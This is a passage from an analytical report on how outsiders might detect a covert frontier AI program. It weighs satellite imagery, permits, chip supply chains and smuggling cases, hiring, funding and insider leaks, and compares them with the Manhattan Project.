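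The four misses don't show where detection starts to fail, because the largest of those sites had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts and the sample contained nothing between that and 10 megawatts. The limit could be anywhere in that gap. The misses also don't establish that small sites are invisible, since a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The perfect score on large sites is also uncertain evidence. A classifier that missed one in ten would still find ten out of ten about 35 percent of the time.

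A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, a search of 100,000 of them would produce 1,000 false leads. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery is well suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look generic, and it regards automated searches as mostly conceptual for now. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 megawatts, but they acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their estimate also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site, for example by changing the cooling design or building underground.

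### Permits in the United States, announcements in China

American permits can reveal what an owner plans to build before satellites can photograph much of it. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air permit, which lists the number and capacity of its generators. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak power, though Epoch AI warns that the largest sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. The permit application may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. In May 2026, when satellite images showed only foundations for New Carlisle's next 14 buildings, an air permit already indicated that the site would grow to 2.3 gigawatts of total facility power.

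Other American records fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI has used building permits, a grid operator's announcements of large new customers, and a tax abatement agreement, in which a local government reduces a developer's taxes. But local governments differ in what they publish. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that there is no public list of planned data centers like the one for power plants. Developers also file under the names of obscure holding companies.

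Permits and satellite images are most useful together, because the images show how much of the permitted plan the owner has built so far. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image in July 2024 marking xAI's existing 8-megawatt substation and a future one of 150 megawatts. In a later image, the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about the size of the second, inferred another 150 megawatts, and found that the utility's announcements matched. It also checked the site's gas turbines, counting 12 in an October 2025 image after xAI had received approval for 15 permanent ones that July. The analyst needed the permit to judge whether xAI was complying. Equipment can also run for months before a permit exists, as the 35 turbines that xAI had installed earlier did.

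A government could presumably keep the permit files for its own site closed, as with utility records. A company hiding from its government would have to build without permits or lie on the applications, and either could give inspectors a reason to visit.

Outsiders have less information about data centers in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that the country's biggest data center tenant does not file a 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States must publish. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

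Some of that confusion comes from a lack of effort, since the same analysts later mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Chinese officials also publish a lot about projects they are proud of. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a government-affiliated institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. At Horinger, land clearing began after an official ceremony.

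The timing of the records may matter as much as their number. New Carlisle's air permit was available about 22 months before the projected opening of the buildings it covers. The Chinese filing that Epoch AI used at Horinger came only about three months before the building's expected opening, when satellite images already showed a nearly finished structure. These are only two sites, but if they are typical, an analyst studying China must rely mostly on imagery for early evidence.

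Analysts may also have less time to collect this evidence. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab whose builders delivered the first 120 megawatts within a year. Its cooling design has no central chillers, so an analyst who expected to see them might underestimate the site. According to a local report, the surrounding industrial zone had 22 data center projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers, so one more project there would not look unusual from above.

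## Chip purchases and the chip supply chain

Even a data center disguised from above needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to produce almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic with data. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins the logic and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory onward, and that a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

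A secret buyer could hide orders for some of these inputs more easily than for others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. An extra order for logic could therefore pass among orders for other kinds of processor, while one for packaging would stand out more because so little of the supply goes to other buyers. A program could avoid this problem by buying finished Nvidia chips, but it would then have to mislead Nvidia or rely on the company's silence.

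### From the factory to the server

TSMC prints the logic onto silicon wafers for a designer such as Nvidia, so its order book shows who ordered how many wafers of each design. The memory makers have similar records of their shipments. TSMC then packages the logic and stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro builds the finished chips into servers and invoices a customer. If a server crosses a border, the exporter files a customs declaration and may need a license. The operator may later ask the manufacturer for support.

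A few companies hold most of these records up to the sale of the server, and the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could demand them. After that, chips are harder to trace. Nvidia typically counts a chip as sold when it reaches the immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and the chip may not be put to use until weeks or months later. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, finds that American chip companies often do not know where their chips end up. They have little legal reason to find out, since an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a willful violation.

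### Chips with no named owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who holds the world's AI compute. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to named companies. It assigned 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use these figures but describe them as numbers of chips rather than H100-equivalents.

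Most of those other owners are probably not hiding. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, national laboratories, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity and probably owned more compute at the end of 2025 than xAI, which had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave alone may therefore account for a fifth of the category's compute.

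Bookkeeping errors can also skew these counts. In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of what remains in the category and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million, which is about the size of Epoch's error, as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster.

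A named owner also doesn't mean that anyone has located the chips. Epoch AI infers ownership from financial data rather than serial numbers. It starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it carried out the plan, so it may have bought 116,000 fewer chips than planned, or the estimate may be wrong. A program inside a company that large could use tens of thousands of chips without changing any published total.

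The count is also becoming outdated. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so the total and the unattributed part have presumably both grown a great deal since. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle hold about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of use, presented in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These estimates cover only five developers, all American and well known.

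### Smuggling as a test of concealment

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions have given Chinese buyers a strong reason to hide their purchases and American investigators a reason to look for them.

For *Covert Compute* (2026), the nonprofit research group C4ADS searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries for traces of this trade. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers often buried the chips in large contracts covering many products, which makes them harder for American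 regulators to spot, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

These are tiny numbers. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would amount to some 440 chips. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the documents named. Estimates of the whole trade bear this out:

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
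|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | No estimate |
| Zakaria | Uses Grunewald and Fist's figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Aqib Zakaria published his estimate at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's result, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) borrowed part of their method, which multiplies the number of vendors in China's gray market by the volume each sells.

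For the other part of its estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and guessed what share of all smuggling had been detected. Its median guess was 25 percent, which would imply a total of 1.1 million. Its range of 10 to 80 percent would imply totals from 2.8 million down to 350,000. These totals make no allowance for false allegations or chips that never arrived. Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

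Forecasts of chip smuggling were less accurate. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate of the number smuggled that year was 11 times as high.

### What investigators caught, and when

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In the first, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The second concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business with state ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and finds that the company's ultimate owners may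 have ties to China.

The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, not just of the chips it may have smuggled. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 chips among the imports, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Outsiders could see the purchases all along, but they became suspicious because of the gap of about 50,000 chips between the two records. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

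The authorities moved slowly. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the US government did not confirm a criminal investigation until November 2026 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist later that month (The News International, *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, 2026). On December 8 prosecutors charged Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese electronics executive who they say diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). They added him to the Super Micro case, which Epoch AI had counted separately from the Megaspeed case, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

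The new charges also allege that the accused got past inspections by showing US inspectors replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's own visits are not a reliable safeguard either. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been installed properly.

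Singapore has been slow too. By June 2025 police there had arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies over servers that had gone on to Malaysia (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). They charged a fifth person that November. That case involves 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

Few people were looking, which may explain part of the delay. Grunewald and Fist found that the American agency responsible had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limited its investigations inside China. A large intelligence service that made chips a priority might do better. Journalists found the gray market without much difficulty, since vendors have to advertise and selling restricted chips is legal within China. *The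 Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them.

A secret program could arrange its own imports without advertising, or buy through brokers who already disguise shipments as tea or toys. Investigators know far more about sellers than about final users, so even a good estimate of the total trade would not show whether one buyer had accumulated 50,000 chips.

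Some buyers have not needed to smuggle chips. For about a year after May 2025, the rules left it unclear whether American companies needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The Commerce Department said on May 31, 2026 that they did need one, but let buyers keep running the chips they already had, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). China can also rent chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts those as well as the chips inside the country.

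### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Even a public AI program's stock of chips can be uncertain. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in a technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the early export controls. The following month Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought legally. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mix of types, including some that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

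The estimates differed partly because DeepSeek had described one training run, while the others were estimating everything it owned. Both 2,048 and 50,000 could therefore be right. The type of chip matters as much as the number. An H20, another of Nvidia's chips for China, performs about 15 percent as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 50,000 chips could supply from 7,500 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix. Although DeepSeek was famous and had published its training methods in unusual detail, outsiders had no audited inventory to settle the question.

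### Purchases by the Chinese military

Armed forces that buy through open tenders have to tell suppliers what they want. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, examined thousands of AI-related procurement documents published by the People's Liberation Army over three years. Hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 were for advanced American-designed chips. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to support modeling of electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

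Requests like this show outsiders the buyer, the chip and the intended use, which satellites cannot. *The New York Times* found that the units seeking Nvidia chips included some that develop nuclear weapons and conduct cyberattacks, according to FDD. Public tenders also reveal buyers outside the armed forces. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents to help the *Times* identify banned Nvidia chips in China. Some of the buyers were already on a US blacklist for supporting China's military modernization, and others were large state-affiliated universities or research labs.

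But the notices do not prove that the chips were delivered, and McFaul and Bresnick caution that they do not show the scale of the army's use of American chips. Sixteen H100s could run existing models but could not train a frontier one. The notices are evidence of many small projects whose owners did not try very hard to hide them. A covert program could buy chips without a public tender, so the absence of a notice for 20,000 chips is weak evidence that nobody bought them. The army can also obtain compute without buying chips. In July 2024, one unit requested time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

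### When a state makes its own chips

A government that relies on domestic chips can keep most sales records within its borders. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Huawei sells, but it assigns them all to Chinese customers as a group. Such totals are too rough to expose a single program. Huawei's Horinger campus appears to hold about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold, so an error of that size in the estimate of total sales could conceal another campus like it.

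American companies that design their own chips leave more public evidence. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, a listed company, and Epoch AI used Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on the chips in 2025.

Domestic production also moves the evidence to an earlier stage of the supply chain. A Chinese chipmaker needs lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and a very large factory, and foreign suppliers have records of whatever it imports. Chinese chip designers have also relied on foreign manufacturers, and US authorities have investigated TSMC over its role in producing chips for Huawei. If China can replace these suppliers, as the builders of the Shenzhen lithography machine hope to do, foreign governments will lose that source of evidence too. They will still be able to see the factories, but a state can run a factory openly and send some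 of its output to a secret customer.

### Checking where chips are

Grunewald and Fist propose making it possible to verify where chips are, or at least that they are not in China. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. A replica server would fail the test because it would lack the chip's secret key.

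By April 2026 Congress had passed none of the dozens of bills to tighten controls on AI technology, according to McFaul and Bresnick. The Commerce Department's guidance the following month required no further checks on where chips end up. Nvidia did announce optional software in December 2025 that lets data center owners monitor their own chips, including where they are, but an owner with something to hide can choose not to install it.

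Mandatory checks would therefore be more useful, since a chip that stopped replying would at least alert investigators to a possible diversion. They still would not know where it had gone, or whether it had just broken or lost its connection. The checks might not cover chips sold before the requirement, and would not cover chips that a rival state made for itself. Even a chip that replied correctly from an approved building could be used there for a secret program.

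## Hiring, spending and leaks

Even if nobody outside can tell what the chips in a building are doing, the people who run them can, and so can some of the people who fund them. An owner can require its staff to keep the work secret, but it has to recruit and pay them, and some will eventually leave.

### Recruitment

Job advertisements reveal more about a program's purpose than about its size, because employers have to name the skills they want. Reuters found that the Changchun institute offering lithography specialists "uncapped" salaries also offered research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000) and 1 million yuan in personal subsidies. Offers like these suggest that the work was urgent, but not that it was going well, since an institute with a stalled project might offer as much.

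A covert employer can also recruit without advertising. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Private approaches leave no public record, but anyone who turns one down can talk about it.

When a well-known specialist changes jobs, outsiders can guess what the new employer wants to build, but not how much progress it has made. The Shenzhen lithography project made such moves harder to notice by recruiting Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. A retired engineer moving home attracts little attention, and European privacy laws limit ASML's ability to track former staff.

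Restrictions on movement are another sign. Huawei employees on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the working week, and the more sensitive teams have limited access to their phones. Their families presumably notice. But these rules show only that the employer has something to protect, which could be an ordinary trade secret. They would also look much the same for a team of 20 as for a team of 2,000.

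### Money

Spending is a better guide to size. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $3.8 billion. A startup has to raise that from investors, who will ask what it is for. A developer that borrows the money has to convince a lender that someone will pay the rent. A listed company reports its capital spending, but only after it has spent the money, and a total as large as Meta's could include a secret site without looking odd.

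A government has fewer people to convince. The same $3.8 billion would be less than 1 percent of a $400 billion military budget, and a vague budget line could cover it. A state can also leave the spending to companies. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei is funding China's lithography suppliers and pushing chipmaker SMIC to use their machines. That money would not appear in the state budget. Budgets can also overstate what a state is doing, since a government may announce a program and never finish it.

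### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) shows how much a company can keep to itself while relying on outside investors, though it is not a covert program. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence, and it does not plan to sell anything in the near future. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) notes that SSI's website held only a short mission statement and a hiring page for a long time.

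Even the public information about SSI's funding and staff is incomplete. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) describes a $1 billion first round, which SSI announced, and a $2 billion second round, which the press reported. It also cites a database total of $7 billion before Nvidia invested, so about $4 billion came from neither round. The article also reports that 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the staff at more than 50, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. If Globes is right, a count of LinkedIn profiles would have missed about a third of the staff.

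Outsiders also know who supplies SSI's compute. SSI relied mainly on Google's TPUs until July 2026, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). That month NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would supply it with Vera Rubin systems, increasing SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. SSI expects to reach that level within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). But outsiders can't calculate SSI's total compute from a tenfold increase unless the starting point is public. The reported size of the investment, $5 billion, is a little more useful. It would pay for about 130 megawatts of computing at Epoch AI's price, though SSI could rent more for a shorter time.

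The evidence on progress is much weaker. Nvidia invested in SSI after a rare look at its secret research, and said SSI had reached significant milestones. Few outsiders could be better informed, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, since Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's chips.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company's first model would be out within days. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which also backs SSI, said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. Online rumors connected the two statements and credited SSI with a model that keeps learning after training. No release seems to have followed by early December. The model may be late, or it may never have been as good as the rumors claimed.

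### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen project was much stricter. Its staff were told that nobody outside the compound could know what they were building, or even that they were there. The recruitment drive behind it began in 2019, and the team finished its prototype in early 2025. Reuters reported on the project that December, so the effort had stayed out of public view for about six years, and the finished prototype for most of a year.

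The project came to light because insiders talked. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, and others confirmed or added details about the recruitment and Huawei's role. The reporters could then connect the insiders' account to public records, including auction listings for old ASML equipment and policy documents offering signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Work on extreme ultraviolet light was not itself secret. Asia Times notes that Chinese media have described two teams developing light sources in parallel. But the public records did not show that anyone had built a complete machine.

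Intelligence services may have known earlier. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, but Reuters mentions no warning about a prototype. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes one China watcher calling the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

Since then, Chinese companies have spoken more openly about the technology. In October 2026 the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own extreme ultraviolet machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years.

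Experts who spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. Reuters' sources were much more optimistic and thought 2030 was realistic for working chips. The experts suspected that the publicity was partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its export controls were futile. A government could plant an anonymous leak for the same reasons, although nothing in the Reuters account suggests that this one was planted.

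### How many people a program needs

SSI's 50 employees may be enough to build a frontier model, but outsiders can't tell until the company releases one. The Shenzhen project had about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling lithography components, as well as its ASML veterans. The largest American AI developers employ thousands of people, but many of them sell or support products, which a secret program would not need to do. A reasonable guess is that 50 to 500 people would have to know a secret program's methods and results, though the lower end is unproven.

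Building and supplying the program takes many more people. In the industrial zone around the Ulanqab campus, data center projects averaged roughly 1,350 construction workers each. Running a large site might then take a few hundred technicians, guards and maintenance workers. Suppliers employ still more people, and China's chip effort alone involves thousands of engineers.

An employer can choose a few hundred researchers individually, pay them well and house them together. It cannot take the same care with thousands of construction workers, many of whom work for subcontractors and will soon move to another site. But these workers know much less. An electrician can see that a building has 100 megawatts of power and rows of server racks, but not what model the servers will train. The owner can tell the builders it is an ordinary data center, which is believable because so many commercial ones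 are being built. Most workers on the wartime atomic bomb project did not know what they were making either.

A secret program can hardly keep its builders from revealing that a large site exists and roughly how large it is. The researchers could reveal its purpose and progress, but there are few enough of them that they might not.

### How insiders' knowledge gets out

A defector can explain a program in detail, but that knowledge starts to go out of date once the defector leaves. A source recruited by a foreign intelligence service can stay in the job and keep reporting, at the risk of being caught each time. Whistleblowers come forward on their own, usually because something at work alarms them. Other disclosures are accidental, such as an employee's online profile or an investor's boast.

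Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI workers may be unusually open to recruitment and that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work. Some care little about whether America or China wins, and would respond better to the argument that only the United States can ensure AI is developed safely. But an intelligence officer without AI training might not recognize important information when a source shares it. AI-assisted surveillance also makes meeting a source more dangerous.

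Mulligan also warns about invented reports. Someone with a plausible job title at a foreign ministry could use a language model to make up a steady supply of secrets and sell them. Suppose a real program has a 30 percent chance of producing an insider report in a given year, and fabricators have a 10 percent chance of producing a similar report where no program exists. The report's diagnostic value is the ratio of those chances, 3, which would raise an analyst's estimate that a program exists from 5 percent to about 14 percent. If AI tools doubled the rate of fabrication, the same report would raise the estimate only to about 7 percent.

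Some proposed treaties would give insiders a formal way to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff can also fail, since some people lie well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using both whistleblowers and interviews to enforce a ban on certain AI research. They also propose tracking chips, but better algorithms could keep improving AI even under a limit on large training runs. Outside a treaty, a government running a secret program would have no reason to let foreign inspectors question its staff. Under a treaty, refusing would look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues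 suggest treating a refusal as a violation.

### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that n people know a secret and that each of them has the same probability, p, of leaking it in any year. If they act independently, the probability that the secret survives for t years is

P(secret survives) = (1 − p)^(nt)

The exponent is the number of person-years during which someone could have talked. Over five years, the formula gives:

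| People who know | p = 0.01% a year | p = 0.1% a year | p = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 200 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret each year, the chance that it stays secret falls to one half after about 690 person-years. That is almost 14 years for a group of 50 and about eight months for a group of 1,000.

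SSI's staff have worked at most about 100 person-years in total since the company began. Even if each employee had a 1 percent chance of leaking the company's results every year, there would be a 37 percent chance that nobody had leaked them so far, so SSI could have kept them secret without unusually discreet employees.

The Shenzhen project is harder to fit to the model because nobody outside it knows how many people were in on the secret. If 200 people knew for six years, the secret would have had an even chance of lasting with a p of about 0.06 percent. If 2,000 knew, p would have had to be about 0.006 percent for the same odds. Outsiders can study only the secrets that came out, so estimates of p from known cases are probably too high.

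The assumption of independence is doubtful because colleagues share managers, pay and worries. Suppose morale is equally likely to be good, making everyone's p 0.01 percent, or bad, making it 0.19 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, but a group of 1,000 now has about a 30 percent chance of keeping its secret for five years, instead of 0.7 percent. The secret usually survives if morale is good, and almost never if it is bad. A program with loyal staff can therefore stay hidden much longer than the average suggests.

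A constant p is also unrealistic. A researcher who has just lost a job, or has watched a model do something frightening, is more likely to talk than one who joined last month. The number of people who know the secret also grows, because those who leave still know it, along with any methods they remember. If a group of 50 replaced ten people a year, 100 people would know the secret after five years.

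To expose a program, a leak also has to reach someone who understands and believes it. If only one leak in five did, a group of 200 with a p of 0.1 percent would have an 82 percent chance of staying secret for five years, compared with 37 percent in the table. A single anonymous claim is easy to dismiss, which is partly why it mattered that Reuters found several people whose accounts agreed.

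## The first atomic programs compared with frontier AI

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of an enormous undertaking that stayed secret. About half a million people worked on it. A few passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, then an ally, but not to Germany, the enemy the project's leaders feared most. The Soviet Union then built a bomb program of similar size, which American analysts spent decades trying to measure from outside. One of their estimates was correct to within about 10 percent, while one of their forecasts was wrong by almost four years.

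### The Manhattan Project's footprint

The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, accounted for 63 percent. Its plants enriched uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, accounted for another 21 percent. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for only 4 percent. Most of the effort went into engineering and construction, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* points out, although people tend to remember the science.

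Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's workforce, which grew from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 in June 1944, in less than two years. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand workers. The total number of people who worked on the project was much higher than the peak because people kept leaving. At Hanford, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on the project by August 1945.

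Oak Ridge's power use is the subject of a long-lived exaggeration. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, wrote that the complex used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States, and a sign described in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* still quotes him. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked the records. In August 1945, when wartime consumption peaked, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours:

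200 million kilowatt-hours ÷ 744 hours = 269 megawatts

The country generated about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours in an average month, so Oak Ridge's share was 0.9 percent. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of the utility's capacity. The utility could hardly have missed a customer of that size, but an outsider with only national statistics probably would have missed it.

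### What outsiders learned

Most Americans first heard of the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Six days later the government released a general technical account, the Smyth Report. The public was astounded, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which compares the project's plant, payroll and labor force to those of the American automobile industry. People near Oak Ridge must have noticed the site sooner, though they had no way to tell what it was for. The Army had bought about 60,000 acres of farmland there, and more than 75,000 people lived on the site by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*.

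German intelligence learned very little about the American bomb project. Wellerstein's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) draws on the conversations of ten captured German nuclear scientists, which the British secretly recorded. Several of them did not believe the first report of Hiroshima. Otto Hahn said that if the Americans really had the bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret." A contact in Switzerland had told Werner Heisenberg about a new American plant for making heavy water, which some reactors need. The project did build such plants, but its big reactors at Hanford used graphite instead.

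In February 1945 Germany radioed an FBI-controlled agent in the United States to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how they coated their uranium rods. It did not ask about enrichment. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris says that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had used captured agents to send Germany a false report the year before. Groves had them describe minor research at a few universities, because he thought a small program would be more believable than none.

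The Soviet Union did much better. In 1942 the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and no longer cited his own work on it, and he concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear program. Spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied the details. Lowenhaupt recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that American analysts came across some of the results more than a decade later, when German scientists who had worked in the Soviet Union described a theory of uranium enrichment that seemed familiar. The theory had come from the wartime papers of Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy.

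The successful discoveries came from a gap in the journals and from insiders, not from the project's buildings, payroll or power use. Germany had no aircraft over Tennessee and no reliable agents on the ground, but a rival with today's satellites would probably have found Oak Ridge while it was still under construction.

### The Soviet closed cities

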